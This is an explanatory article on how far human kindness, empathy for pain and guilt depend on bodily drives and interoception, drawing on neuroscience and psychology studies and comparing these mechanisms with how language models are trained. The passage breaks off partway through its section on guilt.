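# Human kindness, bodily drives and language models: which prosocial mechanisms need a body

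## What are bodily drives, and what could it mean for kindness to depend on them?

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits another, such as helping, sharing, comforting or refraining from harm. In humans it draws on empathy, guilt and the wish to belong, and psychologists and neuroscientists have linked each of these to how the brain senses and regulates the body. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also behave considerately much of the time. They learned this from human writing and later training, and they have no hunger, pain or fatigue. To judge whether that difference matters, we need to know how far human kindness depends on the body, and what "depends" means. We begin with thirst because physiologists understand its mechanism in unusual detail.

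### Sensing and regulating the body

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. The word once referred mainly to sensing the internal organs, but Canino, Raimo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Embodiment of Social Cognition Skills*, use it for sensing the condition of the whole body, including its heartbeat, itches and the "air hunger" of someone short of breath.

Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal variables, such as temperature, blood sugar or the saltiness of the blood, within the range that life requires. A person who sweats for an hour without drinking loses more water than salt, so the blood grows more concentrated. Two small structures deep in the brain, the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and the subfornical organ, detect the change. Both lack the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood away from brain tissue, so their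 cells can respond to sodium quickly, as Wang, Lv and colleagues explain in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (2023). In response, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and the person feels thirsty and looks for a drink. After an infusion of salt water into a vein, drinking starts once the blood's concentration has risen by about 10 milliosmoles per kilogram of water, or only 3 or 4 per cent, according to *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*.

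Animals often adjust their bodies before a deficit arises, to meet needs that the brain predicts, a process called allostasis. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that mice drink more in the two hours before they sleep, ahead of a long stretch without water. Drinking also quenches thirst well before the gut has absorbed anything, and *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) showed that this relief is a prediction too. The researchers recorded from neurons that promote thirst during sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but the water never rehydrates it. The neurons still became less active, in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. The effect wore off with repeated sham drinking, which showed that the animals had learned it. So even a feeling as bodily as thirst depends on more than the current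 state of the blood.

Some physiologists doubt that allostasis needs its own name. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* describes an argument between those who would replace homeostasis with allostasis and those who prefer the terms "reactive" and "predictive" homeostasis. Few dispute that the brain acts before a need arises.

### From the organs to the cortex

Most interoceptive signals start further from the brain than thirst signals do. Receptors in the heart, lungs, gut and blood vessels respond to pressure, stretch and chemistry. Their signals reach the brain mainly through the spinal cord and the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to most of the internal organs. About 80 per cent of the vagus nerve's fibres carry information to the brain rather than from it (Singer and Damasio, *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, 2025).

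Vagal signals arrive at the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that can adjust heart rate or breathing without the cortex. Signals from both routes then pass through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. *Beyond heartbeats* describes the rear of the insula as holding a fairly direct representation of the body's condition, which the front, or anterior insula, combines with motivation. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, helps regulate the organs. Interoceptive regions also send signals to areas that plan movement, so a felt need can shape what a person does.

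Thirst signals enter this system by more than one route. Salt sensors send signals through the thalamus to the insula and cingulate. Blood loss causes thirst by a different route, through pressure receptors that detect the fall in volume and send signals to the brainstem. Damage to one route can therefore leave others working, which makes it harder to learn from patients what life without bodily signals is like.

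Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, scanned 90 adults at rest with an unusually powerful MRI scanner. Activity in the system's regions rose and fell together in a pattern that matched more than 96 per cent of the connections anatomists had traced in other animals, which is good evidence that the regions form a connected system. But the same regions also take part in memory, perception and decision-making, so insula activity in someone watching another person suffer is, on its own, weak evidence that the observer feels anything in the body.

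### Drive as a distance

A drive is a motivating state that grows as an internal variable moves away from its target and eases as the variable returns. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave this old idea a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer usually decides what counts as a reward, but Keramati and Gutkin derived it from the state of the body.

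For a single variable at distance d from its target, their drive is D = d^k, where k is a fixed number. (With several variables, they raise each distance to a power, add the results and take a root.) The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about. In the notation of Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, that is

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1}),

where D_t is the drive before the action, D_{t+1} the drive after it, and β a positive constant that sets the scale.

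Suppose that k is 2, that β is 1, and that a drink always dilutes an animal's blood by 4 units. The value of the drink depends on how thirsty the animal was:

| Blood before | Blood after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 above target | 6 above target | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 5 above target | 1 above target | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| On target | 4 below target | 0 | 16 | −16 |

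Water is most rewarding to the thirstiest animal and punishing to one that doesn't need it. If k were 1, the first two rows would both give a reward of 4, so Keramati and Gutkin chose values that make the drive rise more and more steeply as thirst increases.

They also proved that an agent which maximises this reward keeps its body as close to target as it can, provided that it values earlier rewards above later ones. Without this condition, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent that almost died of thirst on the way would score the same as one that stayed comfortable throughout.

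Learning to reduce a drive can also produce allostasis, in which the body compensates for a disturbance in advance. When experimenters gave animals alcohol each day after a distinctive cue, the animals' body temperature dropped at first, but the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters presented the cue without the alcohol, and temperature rose above normal because the animals' bodies were already compensating for the expected drop. A simulated agent that Keramati and Gutkin trained only to reduce its drive learned the same response.

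These variables all belong to the agent itself, so an agent with this reward alone would give away water only if doing so improved its own condition. For a drive to produce kindness, someone else's need has to affect the helper, and empathy is usually proposed as the link.

### What people mean by empathy

Researchers have no agreed definition of empathy, as *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors* acknowledges, but most distinguish several things that people ordinarily call by that name. Suppose two people are walking in the heat and one has finished her water. Her companion notices her cracked lips and slow replies and works out that she must be thirsty. This is cognitive empathy, which requires no feeling, and even a torturer could have it. If his own mouth seems to go dry and he feels some of her discomfort, he has affective empathy.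 If he wants her to have a drink for her own sake, he feels empathic concern. If her state mostly upsets him and he wants his own unease to stop, he feels personal distress.

Either concern or distress might make the companion hand over his bottle, but if he is distressed, he could relieve that distress equally well by walking on ahead, where he cannot see her. *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern* links concern with altruism, and distress with self-focused reactions that only sometimes include helping. The psychologist Daniel Batson argues that empathic concern produces a truly altruistic motive, and *Individual differences in emotion regulation* cites three decades of experiments in his support. It also cites evidence that sharing a feeling and understanding it are independent, both in behaviour and in the brain. So one of these processes could depend heavily on the body even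 if another hardly does.

### Three ways to depend on the body

*The interactive brain hypothesis* (Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2012) uses a jigsaw puzzle to distinguish the ways a factor can contribute to a mental task. Solving the puzzle requires eyes that can tell shapes and colours apart while the person is working. It also requires some earlier experience of handling and grouping pieces, possibly from years before. Good lighting only makes the task easier. The paper is about social interaction, but the same distinctions apply to bodily signals. Kindness might require them at the moment of acting, might have required them during childhood, or might only be strengthened or weakened by them.

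If kindness needs bodily signals at the moment of acting, an adult who loses those signals should become less kind, however normal their upbringing. Pure autonomic failure offers a partial test. This disease begins in middle age and destroys the nerves that control automatic responses such as a racing heart, so emotion no longer produces the usual bodily changes. The patients in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) did as well as healthy people at a gambling task, at recognising facial expressions, at working out what others think and on tests of social cognition. They did worse only at attributing emotions to others. These results are evidence against kindness needing bodily arousal at the moment of acting, but the tests measured judgement rather than whether the patients helped anyone. The disease also leaves some interoception intact. And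 the patients had decades of ordinary bodily feedback before they fell ill, so they may have formed habits that no longer required it.

If a capacity depends on a bodily signal only during development, people who never had the signal will fail to acquire the capacity, while people who lose the signal late will keep it. People born unable to feel pain are the obvious group to study. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) found that they read pain from faces much as other people do, but rated filmed injuries as less painful than other people did when the victim showed no reaction. Their capacity to recognize pain in others had therefore developed, but incompletely.

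Bodily signals might instead affect the strength of empathy, so that weaker signals would reduce it without removing it. *Autonomic contributions to empathy* (Chauhan, Mathias and Critchley, 2008) reports that fifteen people with autonomic failure scored lower on a questionnaire on emotional empathy than both younger and older comparison groups. Together with the earlier results from the same kind of illness, this suggests that losing bodily arousal makes people share others' feelings less strongly but leaves their understanding of those feelings mostly intact. The study is weak evidence, however, because it relied on self-reports and included only fifteen patients.

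Correlations across healthy people are limited evidence that kindness depends on bodily drives. Studies that compare empathy with skill at sensing one's own heartbeat have produced mixed results. Canino and colleagues tested 82 adults and found that those who reported more bodily sensations were slightly worse at naming the negative emotions of characters in stories, with a correlation of −0.22. Any of the three kinds of dependence could produce a correlation like that, but so could something else, such as anxiety.

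Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, distinguish two ways a mental process can depend on the body. It is weakly embodied if it relies on brain activity that normally handles the body, and strongly embodied if the body outside the brain is part of the process. Weakly embodied empathy could rely for a time on the brain's simulation of a bodily response, much as thirst neurons become less active before any water has reached the blood. The near-normal test scores of people with autonomic failure are consistent with this, and they make it harder to argue that the skills tested are strongly embodied.

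### What a language model has and lacks

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After enough text, the model can continue almost any passage, and it can continue a cruel one as fluently as one in which somebody consoles a grieving friend. In post-training, developers shape the model into an assistant with a particular character. They train it on examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning to favour replies that human raters or other models rate more highly.

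The reward in that last step is a score for an answer and does not depend on the model's condition at the time, whereas the animal's reward for drinking was 64, 24 or −16, depending on its thirst. An ordinary chatbot also has no variable that it must keep in range to continue existing. Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable when its condition affects its ability to look after itself, as when a dehydrated person becomes too weak to fetch water. A model is no more depleted after answering a thousand questions than it was before.

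Within a conversation, a model keeps track of what has happened because the earlier text remains part of its input. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, observe that multimodal models do not otherwise explicitly monitor an internal state over time. Nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the surrounding software stores it as text and supplies it again. Models have internal activity that corresponds to emotion concepts, including the directions that researchers call emotion vectors, but this activity does not measure a supply that could run out.

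Text may also be a poor source of information about what bodies feel like. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compared models with human averages on how bodily sensations relate to beauty and arousal, and found substantial discrepancies. It attributes these to the difficulty of learning interoceptive sensations from language alone. But a model could close this gap in knowledge without coming to need anything.

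All of these absences depend on how a system is designed. Developers can give an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, a budget of money or computing time and a memory that lasts from one session to the next. The simulated agents of Yoshida and Man have energy levels that they must restore with food, and Kadambi and colleagues propose building comparable internal states into language models. A budget resembles a drive only if running low changes what the agent does and running out stops it from acting. A line of text recording a low balance has neither effect unless someone has built or trained the agent to respond to it.

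## Does sharing another person's pain require a body that feels pain?

Pain is a good test of whether empathy depends on the body, because researchers can cause it, dull it and study people who have never felt it. Many of them accept the shared-representation account, which holds that people share another's pain by using part of the brain system that produces their own. If it is right, dulling someone's pain should also weaken their response to other people's, and someone who has never felt pain should have trouble sharing it.

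### Shared regions, separate patterns

The neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this account in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). They scanned volunteers while either the volunteer or their romantic partner, who was in the same room, received a painful stimulus (*Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*). A symbol on a screen showed the volunteer when the partner was in pain. The anterior insula and the front of the anterior cingulate cortex became active in both cases, and more so in volunteers with higher empathy scores. The rear of the insula and the somatosensory cortex, which represents touch and pain at particular places on the body, responded only to the volunteer's own pain. Singer's team concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not its sensory details.

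Later evidence supports the overlap. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (2020) pooled scans of 1,112 participants and found that the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex respond consistently when people see others in pain. The lack of sensory activity may have had more to do with the symbols. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) reports that pictures of wounds activate the somatosensory cortex much more than symbols do. Seeing an injury also strengthens the reflex that pulls a limb away from harm, but so do unpleasant pictures that show no pain. The observer's body may therefore be preparing for danger rather than copying what the other person feels.

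Some of the insula activity that Singer's team saw could have reflected general distress. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (2018) combined many brain-scanning studies and found that empathy for pain and empathy for other unpleasant states activate several of the same regions, including the left anterior insula, although parts of the insula respond more to pain.

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, looked for finer differences. They applied painful heat to the arms and feet of 28 people, then showed them pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. They analysed the brain scans with two patterns, each of which gives every small volume of the brain a positive or negative weight. Multiplying the activity in each volume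 by its weight and adding the results gives a single score, which should rise as the pain gets worse. One pattern came from earlier research on people's own pain. The researchers trained the other on responses to the pictures, and always tested it on people they had left out of the training.

The table gives the percentage of participants for whom each pattern produced a higher score for severe pain than for mild pain. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

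| | Participant's own pain | Pain in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for own pain | 100% | 32% |
| Pattern for seen pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32 nor 64 per cent was reliably different from guessing, so each pattern tracked only one kind of pain. Even within the anterior insula and the cingulate, places with a high weight in one pattern tended to have a low weight in the other. The pattern for pain seen in others relied more on regions people use to think about others' thoughts and intentions.

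Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, object that the instruction to imagine the injuries encouraged deliberate perspective-taking. When their own participants looked at similar pictures while doing an unrelated task, patterns in the insula for felt and seen pain did overlap. But the instruction cannot fully explain the difference between the two. In a follow-up by Krishnan and colleagues, 15 people looked at the pictures without being told to imagine the injuries, and in all 15 the pattern for felt pain still responded more to shocks than to seen pain.

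*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes two challenges to a former consensus. Some researchers think the shared activity represents something more general than pain, and others deny that shared representations for pain exist. Krishnan and colleagues have at least made it unlikely that seeing pain is just a weaker version of feeling it, but two different patterns could still rely on some common process. A more direct test is to change a person's own pain and see whether their empathy changes too.

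### What painkillers do to empathy

An inactive pill can relieve pain if the person taking it believes it is a painkiller, partly because the brain releases its own opioids. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) summarises a series of experiments in which Markus Rütgen and colleagues in Vienna used this effect, called placebo analgesia. People who had taken the pill felt less pain from shocks than a control group. They also rated another person's pain lower and found it less unpleasant to witness, and their left anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded less. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, removed the pill's effects on both their own pain and their empathy.

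People who believe a pill has numbed them might also expect other people's pain to bother them less, and adjust their ratings to match. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this problem by giving 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another, and telling them that both pills were to improve the brain scan. On naltrexone, participants rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else receive shocks. Both effects were modest (0.43 and 0.36 standard deviations), and the researchers had predicted that naltrexone would make pain worse, since it blocks the body's own pain relief. The drug did not reliably change participants' estimates of how much pain the other person was in, or how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

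Participants' own pain and their empathy changed together here, which gives some support to a shared mechanism. But both changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted, the group was small, and Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo studies of empathy all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated.

Other researchers have found similar effects with acetaminophen, the painkiller also known as paracetamol or Tylenol. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way reported in 2016 that it reduced empathy for both physical and social pain (described in Tully and Petrinovic, 2016, *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*). The drug may also dull a person's own distress at rejection. In a later double-blind experiment, in which neither the participants nor the staff knew who had taken the drug, the same team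 found that 1,000 milligrams also reduced empathy for other people's positive feelings (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019, *A Social Analgesic?*).

That last result makes the earlier one harder to interpret. Sharing a friend's happiness involves no pain, so acetaminophen might weaken emotional responses in general, including empathy for pain. The Vienna group's placebo, however, seems to have both a general effect and one specific to pain. It reduced people's responses to unpleasant touch as well as pain, both in themselves and in others, but naltrexone reversed the effect only for pain.

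Braboszcz and colleagues used hypnosis to make participants' right hands less sensitive, which raised the temperature at which heat became painful by an average of 1.3°C. Without hypnosis, pictures of painful situations activated the insula and other pain-related regions more than pictures of painless ones. Under hypnosis, that difference disappeared, although the same regions still responded to rare, surprising pictures. The researchers had usable scans from only 17 people and could not collect ratings of how participants felt, so the changes in brain activity may not have reflected a change in sympathy.

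Hypnosis, placebos and painkillers can all change how the brain responds to pain. But the observers in these experiments were usually not in pain themselves when they watched someone else in pain, so the treatments had no pain signal from the body to block. If empathy depends on pain in these cases, it does so through brain systems that normally process pain, which makes it weakly embodied in Newen and Gallagher's sense.

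If people shared pain in full bodily detail, numbing one hand should reduce their empathy for someone with an injury to the same hand. Hartmann and colleagues (2021) tested this by rubbing an inactive gel on the right hands of 45 people and telling them it was a strong local anaesthetic. The gel reduced pain in that hand, but neither participants' ratings nor their somatosensory cortex responded less to pictures of injured right hands than to pictures of injured left hands. The gel also had no hand-specific effect in another task with the same people, in which a confederate seemed to receive shocks. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gel had slightly reduced empathy for both hands, which fits the idea that people share how bad pain is more than where it hurts. The researchers had excluded 20 people whose own pain the gel did not relieve, which made the test fairly demanding.

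### From sharing pain to relieving it

A person who finds someone else's pain less unpleasant might still help. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* by asking people to exert themselves to spare a stranger electric shocks. Forty-five participants took an inactive pill that a medical student, posing as the study's doctor, described as a powerful painkiller. To strengthen their belief in the pill, the researchers then gave them moderate shocks and told them they had earlier rated the same shocks as very painful. Another 45 participants took no pill and waited.

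Each participant then made 75 choices. If they chose to rest, the stranger would receive six shocks. If they squeezed a handle with 30 to 70 per cent of their full strength, the stranger would receive one to five fewer. If they chose to help but didn't squeeze hard enough, the stranger would receive ten. Each of the 25 combinations of effort and benefit came up three times. In reality, the stranger worked for the researchers and received no shocks.

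The placebo group chose to help less often than the control group when the effort would spare the stranger a single shock, but the groups did not differ reliably when it would spare two or more. When they chose to help, people in the placebo group exerted slightly less force (0.43 against 0.44 on the researchers' scale, or about 2 per cent less). General weakness or laziness is unlikely to explain these differences, because the two groups squeezed about equally hard when they could win money for themselves.

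The researchers did not find lower empathy, which would have been the obvious explanation. The pill reduced participants' own pain, but the two groups rated the stranger's pain, and how unpleasant they found it, similarly. The groups differed by 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 in earlier experiments with a very similar design.

Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless argue that shared feeling explains the effect of the placebo on helping. In an exploratory analysis, participants who felt less pain themselves also found the stranger's pain less unpleasant, and those who found it less unpleasant helped less often. This evidence is weak, partly because the overall relation between pain relief and helping, which the analysis was supposed to explain, was not significant (p = 0.18). Participants also rated their own pain only after making their choices. In addition, people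 who tend to avoid the top of a rating scale would give low ratings to both kinds of pain regardless of what they felt.

The researchers suggest that people feel obliged to help when it would do a lot of good, so dulling their feelings makes little difference. They haven't tested this directly, but it would explain why the placebo mattered only when a squeeze did very little to help. They also cite an experiment in which disrupting the somatosensory cortex changed how closely people's donations followed the pain they saw in another person. Sensory regions may therefore help people judge how much help someone needs, even if empathy does not match pain to a particular part of the observer's body.

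In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2016) trapped a rat in a tube with a door that opened only from the outside. Its cagemates usually learned to free it, but rats given midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, did so less often. They still opened a tube that contained chocolate, so the drug had not simply made them sleepy or clumsy. Another drug, nadolol, blocks the effects of adrenaline on the heart and other organs but mostly stays out of the brain, and rats given it helped as much as usual. In rats, then, helping seems to depend on an anxious response in the brain but not on a racing heart. That response may be closer to personal distress than to concern, since a rat could open the door to end something that alarms it. More distress does not always lead to more helping, since the rats with the strongest stress hormone response helped the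 least.

### People born unable to feel pain

All the people in the painkiller experiments had felt pain throughout their lives. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have felt little or none, because a genetic fault stops them from sensing harmful stimuli. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, a study led by the neurologist Nicolas Danziger, such people recognised pain in faces but underestimated it in films of injuries when the victim showed no reaction. They rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, so they knew what tends to hurt. Their ratings of the films also varied more than a control group's, and they felt less upset while watching.

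Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher estimates of other people's pain, but among the controls the two were unrelated. Someone who has burned a hand can probably remember roughly how much it hurt, while someone who hasn't may have to rely on a more general interest in what other people feel.

*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Danziger's team scanned 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 controls while they watched films of injuries and of faces in pain. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. This is evidence against a simple version of the shared-representation account, which treats such activity as the observer's own pain system at work. Riečanský and Lamm note that patients who feel no pain from a stimulus that would hurt most people still show normal activity in the brain's pain-related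 regions. Such activity is therefore not enough for someone to feel pain, and observing it in a person who watches an injury does not prove that the person shares the victim's pain.

The patients and controls differed in other ways. In the controls, stronger activity in the insula and mid-cingulate went with greater physical arousal, but in the patients it did not. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions near the middle of the brain used for taking another's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger's team suggested that the patients compensate for their lack of pain by thinking about what the other person must be feeling. People born without a limb may do something similar. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (2024), pictures of injuries to the missing limb activate their anterior insula, but they seem to understand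 the pain by inference.

Perspective-taking seems to work well for the patients when the sufferer's face or words provide clues to the pain, but otherwise leads them to underestimate it. The studies measured ratings and brain activity, and did not test whether the patients help people less. The patients have also grown up with other unpleasant feelings, and Jarrett suggests that they may draw on experiences such as grief or rejection to empathise with physical pain.

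### Losing sensation and living with pain

A spinal cord injury can stop an adult's brain from receiving most signals from the lower body. Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 15 people with complete injuries at chest level with 15 healthy people. The injured group averaged 55 on a standard empathy questionnaire, compared with 68 for the controls, and scored lower on both perspective-taking and empathic concern. They also took longer to classify pictures of a needle touching a hand as painful (942 milliseconds, compared with 790), but were not reliably slower with pictures of a cotton bud. The researchers interpret the delay as a weaker empathic reaction, but it could have other causes.

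The groups also differed in chronic pain, which all 15 injured participants had, so it is unclear whether the results suggest that adults need signals from the body to maintain their empathy. Participants who had found their pain more unpleasant over the previous eight months tended to report less empathic concern, with a correlation of about −0.6. Galli and colleagues contrast their results with a 2019 study in which people with spinal cord injuries scored higher than controls on perspective-taking and did not differ reliably on the other parts of the questionnaire. The two studies are hard to compare because the 2019 study did not measure chronic pain, and many of its participants had injuries that were higher up the spine and incomplete.

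Pain is therefore a more likely cause of the injured group's lower empathy than loss of sensation, although the study could not separate the two. Someone in constant pain may have less attention to spare for others. If so, long-term pain may weaken people's concern for others, even though painkillers also seem to weaken their response to others' pain.

### Sensing one's own heartbeat

If people share feelings through their own bodies, those who sense their bodies more accurately might be expected to share feelings more strongly. Researchers usually measure this accuracy by asking people to count their heartbeats for a short time without taking their pulse. Ainley, Maister and Tsakiris (2015), in *Heartfelt empathy?*, compared the results with four measures of empathy and related skills, each in a different group:

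| Measure | Participants | Reliable link with heartbeat counting |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on empathic concern, distress and perspective-taking | 86 | None |
| Questionnaire on cognitive and affective empathy | 34 | None |
| Recognising emotions from photographs of eyes | 97 | None |
| Following instructions from someone with a different view | 60 | None |

Ainley and colleagues offer an explanation that would preserve a role for the body. People who sense their heartbeats well tend to feel emotions more intensely, which should make them share others' feelings more. But they may also distinguish more clearly between themselves and others, which should make them share less, so the two effects might cancel out. This is possible, but the explanation is hard to test because it fits either a positive result or a null result.

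A more basic difficulty is that heartbeat counting may not measure what people feel. For each trial, the score is

1 − |actual beats − counted beats| / actual beats,

and the researchers average it over three trials. Suppose two people feel nothing and simply count one beat per second. If the first has a heart rate of 60 beats a minute, her count will be correct and she will score 1. If the second has a heart rate of 90, he will count two-thirds of his beats and score 0.67, which is close to the averages of 0.61 to 0.71 in these experiments. Guessing of this kind would give higher scores to people with slower hearts, and in all four experiments people with slower hearts did score higher. (Another possibility is that slower hearts pump more blood with each beat and are easier to feel.) The lack of a link with empathy is therefore only weak evidence that sensing the body doesn't matter, and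 positive results from the same task deserve equal suspicion.

Some studies have found links between empathy and signals from the heart. Ainley and colleagues cite one in which people who were good at counting their heartbeats rated pictures of others in pain as more painful and felt more compassion, but no more distress. Other researchers have avoided counting. Heydrich, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Interoception and Empathy Impact Perspective Taking*, cite a link between empathic concern and the brain's electrical response to each heartbeat. In their own experiment, 20 people imagined themselves in the position of a figure on a screen and decided whether its left or right hand was marked. Before each set of trials, the figure's outline flashed in or out of time with the participant's heartbeat. When the figure faced them, the ten participants with the higher empathy scores answered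 about 54 milliseconds faster after flashes in time with their hearts. The others showed no reliable benefit. This is evidence that signals from the heart can affect how some people imagine another's position, but telling a figure's left hand from its right involves no sympathy.

### Which kinds of dependence the evidence supports

These experiments give no good reason to think that people need pain signals from their own bodies while sharing someone else's pain or deciding to relieve it. Observers who are not in pain respond readily to another person's pain, and people who have never felt pain respond in many of the same ways. Empathy may still need brain systems that normally process pain, and the placebo and naltrexone experiments are the best evidence that it does. Other laboratories still need to replicate those experiments, and the largest helping experiment did not find lower empathy,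 which is a reason for caution.

The idea that a person's own pain affects how strongly they respond to another person's pain has better support. But the effect on helping was small and appeared only when the help was worth little, and chronic pain seems to have the opposite effect. A small change in how unpleasant someone finds a stranger's pain is a poor predictor of what they will do about it.

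People can grow up to recognise pain and care about it without ever having felt it, but feeling pain seems to make them better at judging an injury when the victim gives no sign of suffering. It is less clear what a person with no bodily feelings at all could learn. Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, could still be hungry, frightened or out of breath, and any of these might have taught them what it is like to need help.

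## Does guilt need bodily signals?

Guilt arises when people think they have caused harm or are about to, whereas they can share a stranger's pain without having caused it. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* (Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes guilt from embarrassment and shame, which often accompany it. Embarrassment needs a real or imagined audience. Shame is a judgment of oneself more than of what one did, and it tends to make people withdraw or lash out, whereas guilt tends to make them put things right. People often describe guilt as a physical feeling, but until recently researchers had hardly measured what happens in adults' bodies when they feel guilty.

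### The parts of guilt

Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's bicycle, leaves it unlocked outside a shop and comes back to find it gone. He judges that the loss is his fault, feels bad, and wants to make it up to her, perhaps by buying another bicycle. If he had thought ahead before entering the shop, he might have expected to feel guilty if the bicycle was taken and locked it, which would have helped his neighbour without him ever feeling the guilt.

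These parts of guilt can occur separately. An insurance assessor can work out who was at fault without feeling anything, and a shop may replace a faulty kettle only because the law requires it. The body might therefore matter a lot to one part of guilt and hardly at all to another.

Judging that one caused harm seems to be the part of guilt that needs bodily signals least. Ruida Zhu, a psychologist quoted in Neuroscience News, says earlier research identified two triggers of guilt and shame: how severe the harm was and how responsible the person feels for it. An observer who knows something about what harms people can estimate both from the facts. That knowledge need not come from one's own body, since people born unable to feel pain rate written descriptions of painful situations much as others do.

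### A formula for expected guilt

Guilt aversion means choosing so as to avoid the guilt expected from letting someone down. Chang, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, studied it with a trust game. One player, the investor, sends money to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the money, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A purely selfish trustee would send back nothing. Chang and colleagues used a model in which the trustee also cares about disappointing the investor:

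utility = own payoff − θ × max(0, what the other expected − what they got).

Utility measures how much the trustee values an outcome, and θ (theta) is the weight she gives to each unit of disappointment. The "max" means she feels no guilt if she returns more than the investor expected. Since she can't see what the investor expected, she has to rely on her own belief about it.

Suppose that the trustee holds 40 and believes that the investor expects 20 back:

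| Amount returned | Utility if θ is 0.5 | Utility if θ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 40 = 0 |
| 10 | 30 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |

Each unit she returns, up to 20, costs her 1 and reduces her guilt by θ. She returns 20 if θ is above 1 and keeps everything if it is below 1. If θ is exactly 1, she is indifferent between all amounts from 0 to 20. She never returns more than 20, because at 20 she has no guilt left to avoid.

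The formula does not specify what sets θ. It could reflect a sinking feeling in the stomach, a habit from childhood or a number a programmer entered, as in some researchers' simulated agents with a form of guilt. In this model, expecting to feel bad therefore requires a prediction and a penalty but no body. Whether the body produces that penalty in people is a separate empirical question.

The trustee's belief about what the investor expects matters as much as θ. If θ is 2 but she thinks the investor expects nothing, she returns nothing and feels no guilt. So a person can be untrustworthy either because disappointing people doesn't bother them or because they misjudge what people expect.

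Trustees may also return money because they dislike unequal shares, a motive that *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity* contrasts with guilt aversion. Someone who only wanted equal shares would return the same amount whether the investor expected 10 or 20.

To test whether expectations matter, Chang and colleagues had 30 students act as investors with one another. Each student had $10 to invest per round and said how much they expected back. The experimenters multiplied the amount invested by four. Seventeen of the students later played 28 rounds as trustees in a brain scanner, deciding how much to return in response to the real offers. On average, they believed investors expected 44 per cent of the multiplied sum, and they returned 38 per cent. Their returns closely followed their beliefs, rising by about 90 cents for each extra dollar they thought the investor expected.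 Afterwards, they said they would have felt guiltier if they had returned less.

### What the brain and body do during guilt

When the trustees returned exactly what they thought the investor expected, their insula and anterior cingulate cortex were more active than when they returned less. When they returned less, the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was more active. The insula response was also stronger in trustees who said they would have felt guiltier about returning less. Trustees earned less when they met expectations ($12.28 a round, against $14.58), but the insula result held after the researchers adjusted for the amount of money returned, so it was probably not just due to the lost earnings.

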